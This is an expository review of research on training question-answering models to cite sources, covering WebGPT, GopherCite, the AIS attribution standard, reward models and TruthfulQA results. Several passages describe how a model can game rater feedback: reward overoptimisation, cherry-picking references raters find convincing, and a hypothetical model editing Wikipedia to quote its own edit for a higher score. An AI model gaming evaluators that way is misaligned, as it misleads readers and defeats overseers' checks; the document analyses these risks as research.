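# Factuality and explainability as targets of human feedback in question answering: does training models to cite sources make their answers truer?

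## Support, truth and explanation in question answering

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of web pages and books, then train it further to behave like an assistant. Nothing in the first stage favours a true sentence over a false one that people write just as often. The resulting models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources.

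Since 2021 developers have tried to reduce such errors by having models show their sources. The model searches for sources and reads them, a step called retrieval, then writes an answer with quotes or links attached. Raters, whom the developer pays or invites to judge answers, check the answer against those sources, and the developer uses their judgements in training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described the first large example, an OpenAI system built on the language model GPT-3. DeepMind's GopherCite, which backs its answers with verbatim quotes, soon followed. Developers hoped that raters would judge such answers more accurately and that models would fabricate less. Readers would also get a kind of explanation, a page they could open to see why the model answered as it did.

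### Why raters check sources instead of facts

Suppose a model explains in two paragraphs how aspirin thins the blood. A rater without training in pharmacology cannot tell the right enzyme from a wrong one with a similar name. A search engine helps, but the rater still has to find pages on each claim, decide which to trust and read them. Two raters may do this differently and reach opposite verdicts.

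Nakano and colleagues did not require WebGPT's raters to research claims independently, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and checking them often takes expertise even with a search engine. Instead, the raters judged whether each claim had support, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. The team expected this easier question to produce more accurate feedback. It also expected less noise, since a developer can write an unambiguous procedure for comparing a claim with a passage, and raters who follow the same procedure agree more often. The argument rests more on the team's experience with its raters than on a controlled comparison. In its favour, raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, so the team never directly measured how often WebGPT hallucinated.

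The price is that the rater now answers a different question from the one the reader cares about.

### Factuality, support and citation faithfulness

Factuality is whether an answer's claims are true. Support is whether a given source backs a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Many papers call this attribution or groundedness. Citation faithfulness is whether the model used the cited source to produce the claim, rather than adding the citation afterwards.

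Saturn's moons make a convenient example, because astronomers keep finding more of them and web pages go out of date. An undated copy of NASA's *Saturn Moons Facts* puts the number at 146. That was the right count from May 2023 until March 2025, when astronomers announced another 128 moons at once. By June 2026 the confirmed total stood at 293, against 115 for Jupiter, according to *Six Moons of Saturn* (2026), from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day. Now imagine that someone asks a model in December 2026 how many moons Saturn has, and that the model gives one of these answers:

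| Answer | Cited page | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saturn has 146 moons." | The older page (146) | No | Yes |
| "Saturn has 293 confirmed moons." | The older page (146) | Yes | No |
| "Saturn has 293 confirmed moons." | The 2026 page (293) | Yes | Yes |
| "Saturn has 115 confirmed moons." | The 2026 page (293) | No | No |

A rater who looks only at the source passes the first answer and fails the second, although the second would serve the asker better.

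A recently updated page can also contain errors. The German Aerospace Center updated *Saturn's moons and rings* in October 2026, and the page gives the current count of 293 moons, but the preceding sentence still ranks Saturn behind Jupiter in number of moons. If a model quoted both sentences, its answer would be fully supported by the source and still half wrong.

Citation faithfulness is not in the table because readers cannot judge it from the answer alone. Suppose two models both give the answer in the third row. One opened the 2026 page and copied the number. The other produced 293 from its training, then searched for a page containing that figure and linked to it. A rater marks both answers as true and supported because they are identical. But only the first model's citation explains its answer, since a different number on the page would have changed that model's answer and not the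 other's. A citation can also be faithful without supporting the answer. For example, the model that gave the fourth answer might have used the page but mistaken Jupiter's number for Saturn's.

### The standard definition of support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) introduced what has become the standard definition of attribution, in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In the simplest case, a system produces a sentence *s* that makes sense on its own once the reader knows the time of speaking, along with *P*, a part of a larger body of text, such as a paragraph from a web page. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*". One statement that passes this test is "According to NASA's page, Saturn has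 146 moons".

Most sentences in a conversation depend on what was said before. In the paper's running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was at its release. The system replies that he was 25. Before applying the test, a rater has to expand this reply into the full proposition that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out. If no clear expansion exists, the reply fails as uninterpretable. A source can support the proposition without containing it word for word. A paragraph with Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) is enough, because the reader can work out his age. How much inference to allow is a matter of judgement, though. Three running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support a total of 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy only if the rater knows that those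 three films make up the trilogy.

Raters apply the definition in two stages:

1. They see the system's output and any earlier conversation, without the source, and say whether they can understand all of it. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source here. With the source in view, raters tend to forgive a vague answer because the page fills the gaps.
2. If the output is understandable, they see the source and say whether it fully supports all of the information. A single unsupported detail sinks the whole output, and so does misleading wording or missing context.

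Five raters judged each item and the majority decided. On QReCC, a set of conversational questions, pairs of raters gave the same verdict on support 89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76. Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the authors agreed on their own verdicts for 50 of the answers, and individual raters matched them 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.54. The experts were usually stricter. In one disputed case, the answer named John Mayer as the creator of a charity, while the matching sentence in the source gave only the surname. So support is easier to judge than truth, but even trained full-time raters sometimes disagree about it.

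Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of AIS. They take the source as given and treat its quality as something to measure separately, so the answer of 146 moons gets full marks under AIS alone. WebGPT's raters, by contrast, had to rate the trustworthiness of any reference an answer relied on, so their notion of support included some factuality.

A low AIS score is likewise weak evidence about a reply's truth or quality. The researchers also scored human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations that pairs each reply with a sentence from Wikipedia. Raters found only 15.6% of the understandable human replies fully supported, compared with 92.4% for a model trained to stick closely to the source. They were checking whether the paired sentence supported everything in the reply, and people in conversation add things of their own.

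A sanity check in the same study shows that support differs from citation faithfulness. The researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google language model, on QReCC. Some versions received the relevant document along with the question, and others received only the conversation. Raters judged 87 to 88% of the understandable answers from the first group to be supported, compared with 22 to 25% from the second. The second group's supported answers cannot have come from the documents that backed them, because those models never saw the documents.

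### From comparisons to training

Raters' verdicts change a model only once they enter its training. The method that Nakano and colleagues used, preference training, starts from a model that has already learned to imitate human demonstrations of the task. The developer samples two answers to the same question and asks a rater which is better, or whether they tie. Thousands of these comparisons then train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer with its references and puts out a single number *r*. The scores relate to the raters' choices by a formula:

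$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that the rater chooses A. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. When A scores one point higher, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

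Only the differences between reward scores are meaningful, because adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A high reward is therefore a prediction that raters would pick this answer over others, not a probability that the answer is true.

The developer can use the reward model in two ways. The simpler is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model generates *n* answers to a question and returns the one the reward model scores highest. WebGPT's largest version generated 64. Best-of-*n* sampling requires no further training, but each question takes many times more computation.

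The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives their scores and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Written for a whole answer, the quantity to maximise is:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})}$$

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalised. The penalty is included because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited number of comparisons. A model optimised hard against it can produce answers unlike any the raters judged, and their scores can keep rising even as raters would like them less. This is called overoptimisation, and best-of-n sampling can also cause it.

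No one in this pipeline checks an answer against the facts unless a rater does. If raters prefer answers whose citations merely look impressive, the reward model will score such citations highly, and both methods will produce more of them.

### The question sets

What an experiment can show about truth depends a good deal on its questions. ELI5 is named after "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A typical question is why society decided that certain words are "bad". Answers are a paragraph or longer, and the highest-voted reply serves as the reference. This is a weak standard because many questions attract only a few low-effort replies, and the people asking wanted an original simplification more than a survey of sources. Automatic scores based on word overlap were meaningless for such long answers, so Nakano and colleagues relied on human comparisons.

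Natural Questions, which Google researchers released in 2019, contains real queries to Google's search engine. For each query, annotators looked at a Wikipedia page and marked the passage that answers it, along with a short answer, where the page had one. A system that finds the right passage and copies from it will usually be right, so answers on this set are rarely supported but false, or true but unsupported.

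*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin, Hilton and Evans tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently got right. Each answer is scored separately for truth and informativeness. It is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, and informative if it tells the asker something relevant. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would therefore score 100% on truth and 0% on informativeness.

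Scoring informativeness as well as truthfulness makes a large difference. The best GPT-3 setup gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The remaining 37% were truthful but said nothing useful. A human participant with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time. An outside checker disagreed with 7 of 100 reference answers. The models are long obsolete, but the case for keeping the two scores separate does not depend on them.

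### Copied errors and fabrications

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA around imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that are likely given the text a model learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest answered, "You smash a mirror," which was useless but harmless. The large model was better at imitating human text, which includes this superstition. More data and a bigger network would not remove this kind of error, because the training objective favours it.

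Other falsehoods occur when a model fails at its training objective. The product of 1,241 and 123 is 152,643, but GPT-3 gave 14,812, an error it did not learn from human writing. Nakano and colleagues put most hallucinations in this second class, including invented details that look plausible at a glance.

There is fairly good evidence that TruthfulQA mostly catches copied errors. Within each family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful on it. The phrasing of the questions was probably not to blame, because the larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Rewording the original questions also made little difference. The researchers concede that subtler weaknesses, involving meaning rather than form, are harder to rule out.

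Citation training needs different checks for fabricated details and popular misconceptions. A rater who asks for support has a good chance of catching a fabricated detail, because usually no page supports it. But many pages repeat popular misconceptions. A model that accurately quotes a page repeating the misconception about broken mirrors will pass the AIS test with a false answer. Lin and colleagues thought that retrieval could help with truthfulness if models manage to avoid unreliable sources.

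## WebGPT: browsing and rater comparisons

OpenAI published WebGPT in December 2021, three months after TruthfulQA appeared. The system connects GPT-3 to Microsoft's Bing search engine, which already filters out many poor sources. OpenAI trained the model to choose what to search for, open pages, copy useful passages and turn them into an answer of about a paragraph. It learned partly from people demonstrating the task and partly from raters comparing its answers. In the results, the effects of these two kinds of training are hard to separate from the effect of having a search engine.

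### The text browser

GPT-3 reads and writes only text, so Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser for it. At each step the model receives a written summary of the situation and replies with one command. In one example from the paper, the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The summary contains the question, the one passage the model has collected so far, its four past actions (a search, a click, a quotation and a step back), the text of the current page, and the number of actions left (96).

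The model can search Bing, click a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, return to the top, go back, or quote from the page. It can also stop browsing, either to write an answer or to skip the question as nonsensical or controversial. Any other text uses up an action and has no effect. The summary is the model's only memory, so it loses the content of any page it doesn't quote from.

The model collects references with the quote command. It types out a passage, or just its beginning and end, and the browser searches for that text on the current page, ignoring differences in case and spacing. The browser saves the passage, with the page's title and domain, only if it finds a match, so the model cannot invent a quotation and list it as a reference. Browsing ends when the model stops it, runs out of actions or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes. The model then gets a new prompt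 containing only the question and the numbered quotes, and writes an answer that cites them by number.

WebGPT collects quotes before it answers, so its citations are more likely to be faithful. Developers can also replay every search and click. But the model may still quote a page because the page supports an answer it was already going to give.

To guard against copying, the team also removed Reddit and Quora from the search results and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

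### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 had not been trained on the browser's commands, so the team first hired people to demonstrate them. These demonstrators answered questions in a graphical version of the browser, with essentially the same information and commands as the model, and took about 15 minutes per question. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, 92% of them for ELI5 questions. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict the demonstrators' actions, producing the imitation model that the rest of the method builds on.

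Raters then made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, nearly all to ELI5 questions, at about ten minutes each. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference the answer relies on.
4. Mark how much support each claim has and how relevant it is to the question.
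5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

For the last step, the team gave raters a rough order of priority: unsupported information, whether the answer addressed the core question, additional helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant material. The raters judged support without doing their own research.

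The team trained the reward model only on step 7, the overall verdict. Raters gave this verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which the team collapsed into better, worse or equal. For most of the project, the other steps were optional in 90% of the comparisons. The team did try training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. So the reward model learned about support only through the overall verdicts. If raters missed an unsupported claim, or forgave it because the answer was otherwise helpful, their verdict did not teach the reward model to penalize it.

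Pairs of raters agreed on the overall verdict 73% of the time, and raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. (When one person chose a tie and the other had a preference, it counted as half an agreement, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.) These figures cover overall usefulness and don't measure how consistently people judged support, which was supposed to be easier to judge. The team hired only 56 contractors, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most active provided about half of the data.

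Raters could also leave written reasons for their choices. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 50 of these reasons and 50 from experts they had hired in fields such as biology, economics and law. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and WebGPT's raters 20 times. The experts also based their choices on completeness twice as often (12 times against 6), while WebGPT's raters more often based theirs on conciseness or specific detail.

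One WebGPT rater marked down an answer for describing pi bonds, a type of chemical bond, as the weakest, when its sources supported only the claim that they are weaker than sigma bonds. Raters don't need to know chemistry to catch this kind of error, but they would need to know some to notice an important omission.

The gap between 36 and 20 probably overstates the difference between the two groups. They judged answers to different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much. The experts' form also included an explicit question about whether either answer contained factual errors.

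### What raters preferred

The team built three versions of WebGPT, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Each version combined imitation with best-of-*n* sampling, with *n* set to 4, 16 and 64 respectively. About 16,000 of the comparisons went into training the reward models, and the team kept the rest for evaluation. The main preference results are all for the largest size, with ties counted as half:

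| Answers compared | Main difference | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 vs human demonstrators | Model or person, using the same browser | 56% |
| Best-of-64 vs top Reddit answers | Web research without visible citations, or a forum reply | 69% |
| Best-of-64 vs imitation model | Reward model picks from 64 attempts | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning vs imitation model | Further training on the reward model's scores | 58% |

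When raters compared the model's answers with the demonstrators', they followed the usual procedure and could see both sets of references. Nakano and colleagues took the 56% as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people should not beat them. They allowed that an imitator might still do so by smoothing out the occasional mistakes of the individuals it copies.

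Raters found the best model's answers more useful than the demonstrators', but not noticeably better supported by evidence. In its summary of the project, OpenAI describes the best model's answers as about as accurate as the demonstrators'. Xu and colleagues later compiled 149 of the factuality judgements, covering several versions of WebGPT, and raters favoured the human answer in 52% of them. Factuality here meant that the quoted evidence supported everything in the answer.

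The Reddit comparison came closer to testing whether answers were true. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so the team removed the citations from WebGPT's answers. It hired new raters, who had not seen the detailed instructions, and asked them which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which was more helpful overall. It told them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine.

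The 69% is for overall helpfulness, though, and the team considered this comparison less meaningful than the one with demonstrators. The raters had no references to check claims against, and because their instructions were short, it was unclear what they based their choices on. They could also recognize WebGPT's answers by their style, and some Reddit answers relied on links that raters were told not to open. An earlier system, tested against the same kind of reference answers, had won only 23% of the time, but it used far less computation than even the smallest WebGPT.

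The last two rows of the table show the reward model's contribution most clearly, because both sides start from the same imitation model. A 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points on the reward scale. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by only about 0.13 points, which corresponds to a 53% preference. If that trend continued, matching the gain from best-of-64 would have required more than fifty times as many demonstrations. Comparisons were evidently a good use of the raters' time, at least for producing answers that raters like.

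Reinforcement learning used the same reward model but gained less than best-of-64. Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations. Best-of-64 makes many more attempts, and because the web is unpredictable, it helps to visit many pages and judge afterwards which were useful. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-*n* sampling, so reinforcement learning may have exploited its errors more easily. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-*n* alone, perhaps because reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts less varied.

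Reinforcement learning lost much of its early lead over imitation once the team tuned the imitation baseline's training length and sampling settings more carefully.

### The truth scores

TruthfulQA gives the most direct evidence about truth because its scorers check answers against reference answers rather than the page the model cited. The table shows the largest GPT-3 model with a plain question-and-answer prompt and with a "helpful" prompt that encourages truthful answers. People scored the answers in every row.

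| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, plain prompt | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, helpful prompt | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | 75% | 54% |
| Human with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The improvement is larger in the second column of percentages. With the helpful prompt, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, a response that counts as true, and 42% of its answers were false. WebGPT almost always gave a substantive answer, yet only 25% of its answers were false.

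Several details of the test could have exaggerated this improvement. Nakano and colleagues had people score WebGPT but used a fine-tuned GPT-3 model as an automatic judge to score GPT-3. Lin and colleagues had scored the same GPT-3 setups both ways. With the helpful prompt, GPT-3 scored 57.2% from the automatic judge and 58.1% from people. With the plain prompt, it scored 20.6% and 20.4%. The change of scorer therefore explains almost none of the gap. People were the better choice for WebGPT because the automatic judge was less reliable on long answers. When Lin and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to write at length, the judge agreed with people only 80% of the time.

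TruthfulQA's design also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had filtered 437 of the questions against it, using the plain prompt. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on GPT-3. With the helpful prompt, the stronger of the two baselines, GPT-3's average truth score was 0.595 on those 380 questions and 0.586 on the full set, so the filtering made little difference. It made a larger difference with the plain prompt, where the scores were 0.284 and 0.209.

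Truncation is harder to correct for. TruthfulQA expects short answers, so the team cut WebGPT's answers off after 50 tokens (word fragments, amounting to perhaps 35 or 40 words) and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. The scores therefore ignore any false claims or corrections that came later in an answer. Truncation also left 74 answers blank across the three versions of WebGPT, about 3% of the total, and these counted as true but uninformative. If they were spread evenly across the versions, they added about three points to the 75% of answers rated true and nothing to the 54% rated both true and informative.

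None of this comes close to explaining the rise from 21% to 54%. WebGPT answered more of these questions both truthfully and informatively than GPT-3 did. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you.

WebGPT also made errors that can be missed when checking only whether the sources support an answer. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues, who chose this example to show a failure, blame such answers on quotes from highly unreliable sources. They suspect that training on ELI5 had not prepared the model for questions that lead to unreliable pages, and suggest adding deliberately misleading questions to the training.

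The WebGPT team attributes the model's successes to Bing's filtering of sources and to instructions telling the people who trained the model to prefer reliable ones. Only the instructions could have worked through those people, so by the team's own account, part of the credit belongs to the search engine. Systems that cite evidence do not always get this benefit, since DeepMind's GopherCite had the opposite result on TruthfulQA.

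### Separating retrieval from feedback

WebGPT differs from GPT-3 in at least four ways. It can search the web, it has learned from thousands of demonstrations, it has a reward model trained on raters' comparisons, and its largest version generates 64 answers to each question. The TruthfulQA comparison changes all four at once. Every WebGPT model in that test used best-of-*n* sampling, so there is no score for a model trained only on the demonstrations. There is also no score for a GPT-3 that received Bing's results along with the question.

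The trend with model size has the same problem. The share of true and informative answers rose from the smallest WebGPT model to the largest, unlike with GPT-3. But the number of attempts also rose, from 4 to 16 to 64, so the improvement might come from model size, from the reward model choosing among more attempts, or from both.

Models without a browser also improved on TruthfulQA, so citations were not necessary for progress on this test. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report significant improvement by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, and by an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it had been given a prompt encouraging honesty. WebGPT scored highest.

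Another WebGPT appendix has the best evidence on how much a system can gain without any rater comparisons. The team tested the 175-billion-parameter imitation model on TriviaQA, a collection of short questions from trivia websites, taking one answer per question and using no reward model. Because WebGPT writes paragraphs and TriviaQA expects a name or a phrase, the team fine-tuned a separate GPT-3 on 256 questions to give the short answer after reading WebGPT's output. As a baseline, the team fine-tuned another GPT-3 in the same way but without that output.

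On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 58.7% of questions correctly on its own and 69.5% with WebGPT's help, which removed about a quarter of the errors. The gain was larger, from 39.0% to 52.4%, on questions that did not overlap with TriviaQA's training data, so the model was not just recalling answers it had seen. The browser blocked trivia websites during the test. The overall score with WebGPT was about level with UnitedQA, a specialised system whose versions scored between 68.9% and 70.5%.

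TriviaQA answers are either right or wrong, so WebGPT's 11-point gain is a gain in factuality. It came from search and demonstrations alone, without rater comparisons, which is evidence against crediting human feedback for all of WebGPT's truthfulness. The comparisons may still have made answers truer on other tasks, since finding a name is different from explaining how something works. The team also did not run a best-of-64 version on TriviaQA to see whether it would score higher.

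In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the documents from the effect of the model that reads them. They gave GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Alpaca the passages WebGPT had collected for 100 ELI5 questions. Three annotators then judged whether the passages supported each sentence of the answers.

| Model | Sentences fully supported, with WebGPT's passages | Without any passages |
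|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 95% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 22% |
| Alpaca | 61% | 23% |

Giving GPT-3.5 the passages WebGPT had picked raised its support by 63 percentage points, without any training in WebGPT's browser. WebGPT scored another 10 points higher, probably partly because it was trained to answer from quotes. The test slightly favours WebGPT, because it had picked the passages for its own answers. The test also can't separate the effect of training on demonstrations from the effect of training on rater comparisons, and WebGPT started from GPT-3, not GPT-3.5. The percentages measure whether the passages support the answers, not whether the answers are true.

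The same study offers limited evidence that WebGPT had learned to search well. For 20 questions, Chen and colleagues judged whether the collected passages contained enough information to answer them. WebGPT's passages were sufficient for 85% of the questions, the human demonstrators' for 50%, and those found by typing the question into Bing for 45%. With only 20 questions these figures are rough, but the gap between WebGPT and plain Bing is large, so some of the benefit of retrieval came from training the model to search.

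There is less evidence about fabricated details, which the team did not measure directly. Nakano and colleagues believe that WebGPT fabricates less than GPT-3 on ELI5, for two indirect reasons: earlier research had found that retrieval reduces hallucination, and WebGPT matched its human demonstrators on factual accuracy. The first reason supports using retrieval, with or without feedback from raters. The second relies on judgements of support and compares WebGPT with people, not with GPT-3. Their conclusion is still plausible, because the false statements they noticed were mostly slips in paraphrasing or combining sources, not wild inventions.

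### Cherry-picked references and loaded questions

Raters see only the passages that the model quoted. Suppose that five pages discuss whether a supplement works, and four conclude that it does not. A model that quotes the fifth page accurately can get full marks for support, and a rater who does no independent research never learns about the other four. Rating the trustworthiness of sources helps only if the fifth page looks dubious. Best-of-64 makes this worse, because different attempts can turn up different pages, and the reward model selects the combination of answer and references that raters are likely to prefer.

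Nakano and colleagues themselves warned that their procedure rewards models for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly reflect the evidence. They expected this problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions, and later experiments did find that feedback can reward convincing errors. In its summary, OpenAI also predicts that citing sources will eventually not be enough for people to evaluate factual accuracy.

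The team thought it saw early signs of cherry-picking when it tested WebGPT on loaded questions in a small experiment. For each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, the researchers wrote a sceptical question, a neutral one and one that took the false belief for granted. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the loaded one was why the government faked it. All three versions of WebGPT answered the 60 questions. The researchers fact-checked the central or specific claims in each answer and marked the answer as inaccurate if more than about a quarter of them could not be easily verified.

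Loaded questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical ones, at every model size. The researchers call this result suggestive but say the sample was too small for definite conclusions. They also recorded whether each answer affirmed or rejected the false belief. All three models rejected it more often than they affirmed it, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models. The researchers found no clear evidence that the tendency depended on how the question was worded.

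That second result fits poorly with the paper's main text, which says that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question. Perhaps it does so with ordinary questions and less often with famous conspiracy theories, but the experiment cannot show that. The experiment also did not cover the pages WebGPT passed over, so it cannot show whether a one-sided answer came from cherry-picking or from one-sided search results. The worry about cherry-picking rests mainly on the incentive evident in the design, and much less on these 60 questions.

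An answer can also be one-sided when the question contains no false belief. The team asked the imitation model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty of the answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on a specific culture other than American. Such an answer would give a reader outside the United States the wrong impression, even if every sentence in it had a good source. Rater comparisons cannot have caused this, because the imitation model uses no reward model.

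Readers may also trust cited answers too much. Nakano and colleagues point out that WebGPT makes fewer false statements than GPT-3 but looks more authoritative, partly because of its citations. People already tend to rely too heavily on automated advice (automation bias). If citations make readers less careful, they could end up believing more false statements even though WebGPT makes fewer. The team did not test this by measuring how much readers trusted the answers.

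Nakano and colleagues also consider an even more direct way for a model to produce convincing references. WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, but if it had been able to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia and then quoted its own edit. It could have learned to do this without a human demonstration. If it had tried this during reinforcement learning and received a better score, it would have become more likely to do it again. Nakano and colleagues judged that WebGPT itself posed very little risk, but argued that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving them web access, even during training.

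The WebGPT paper suggests debate as a remedy for cherry-picking, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the supplement example, a second model would be rewarded for finding the four pages the first left out, and the rater would see all five.

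## GopherCite: answers backed by verbatim quotes

In March 2022, three months after WebGPT, DeepMind published GopherCite, a system that answers a question with a short claim and one exact quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The team also scored one set of its answers for both support and truth, and the two scores differed widely.

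The summary *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) on DeepMind's website gives an example of the errors the team wanted to prevent. When asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but 1936 is wrong. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the two correct dates, so a reader can check the answer in a few seconds without opening the page.

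### From question to quote

GopherCite sends the question verbatim to Google Search and collects up to ten of the top pages, whereas WebGPT browses. Many pages are too long for the model's input, so the software keeps only the text around the snippet that Google returned. The model then writes several answers, each based on a single page, taking the pages in turn. A reward model scores every answer, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With 64 answers and ten pages, each page is used six or seven times, so best-of-64 sampling selects a source as well as an answer.

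Each attempt is one string of text that contains a claim, the title of a page and a quote, with special markers between them. In one example, about the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog" and the quote is a sentence that introduces the show's characters. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of the whole string splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{claim}, \text{quote} \mid q, d) = P(\text{claim} \mid q, d) \times P(\text{quote} \mid \text{claim}, q, d)$$

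Here *q* is the question and *d* the retrieved text. The model writes a claim first and then picks a quote to support it. The retrieved text is in its input from the start, but Menick and colleagues concede that their method doesn't guarantee that the quote shows why the model made the claim. This order is useful because a developer can supply a claim from elsewhere and have the model find a quote for it.

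A technique called constrained sampling keeps the quotes exact. A language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities. Once GopherCite has written the marker that opens a quote, the software rules out every token that would not continue a passage in the retrieved text. Suppose the quote so far is "Red Bull's slogan" and those words occur only once on the page, followed by "is". The model can then only write "is" or close the quote. The same rule applies to the page title. The claim itself is unconstrained, so the technique prevents invented quotations but relies on the raters to judge whether claims are invented. Even without the constraint, the largest model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time after a short period of training.

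### Screened raters and a reward model that reads only the quote

DeepMind trained GopherCite without the kind of human demonstrations that WebGPT had learned from. The team showed Gopher a few worked examples, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and asked raters which were good. About 5,000 of the approved answers served as the first training examples. Raters then judged the improved model's answers, and their judgments provided data for the next version. The team repeated this cycle four times for short factual questions and twice more for ELI5.

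Menick and colleagues selected their raters strictly. All lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers rated 20 comparisons themselves, asked 100 people from a crowdsourcing platform to rate the same ones, and kept those who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. Only 24 passed, and three more rounds brought the pool to 113. This kind of screening reduces noise, but it also means that the raters largely apply the researchers' own standard.

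Raters saw two answers to the same question, each with its claim, page title and quote. They could not see the web address, and the instructions told them not to search for anything. They judged each answer on two criteria:

- **Plausible:** the claim would be a reasonable, on-topic reply if someone asked the question in conversation.
- **Supported:** the quote is enough, without further information, to convince the rater that all of the claim is true. A rater who happens to know that the claim is false should not mark it as supported.

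They then chose the better answer. If only one of the two met both criteria, they were instructed to prefer it. Otherwise they could favour the more helpful or more fluent answer, or the one with less to read.

An answer can pass one test and fail the other. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quote fully supported this claim, but the reply didn't explain why. Asked on which day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines from the poem that contain no date. Raters found this claim plausible but unsupported.

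This definition of support is closer to truth than the AIS test, which covers only what follows from the source, because it lets raters use what they already know. But Menick and colleagues told raters, in instructions they published in full, to assume that Wikipedia is always correct and that every quote comes from it, although GopherCite also quoted from the wider web. So GopherCite's raters, unlike WebGPT's, had almost no reason to think about how trustworthy a source was.

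The reward model is a much smaller relative of Gopher with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 33,242 pairs of answers, more than half of them to Natural Questions and only 5,338 to ELI5. They generated and labelled 5,817 of these pairs automatically, without raters, from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. Some of the generated pairs contained a claim and its negation, both with the same quote. Others contained the same claim twice, with random sentences as one of the quotes. The researchers rated 50 of the generated pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

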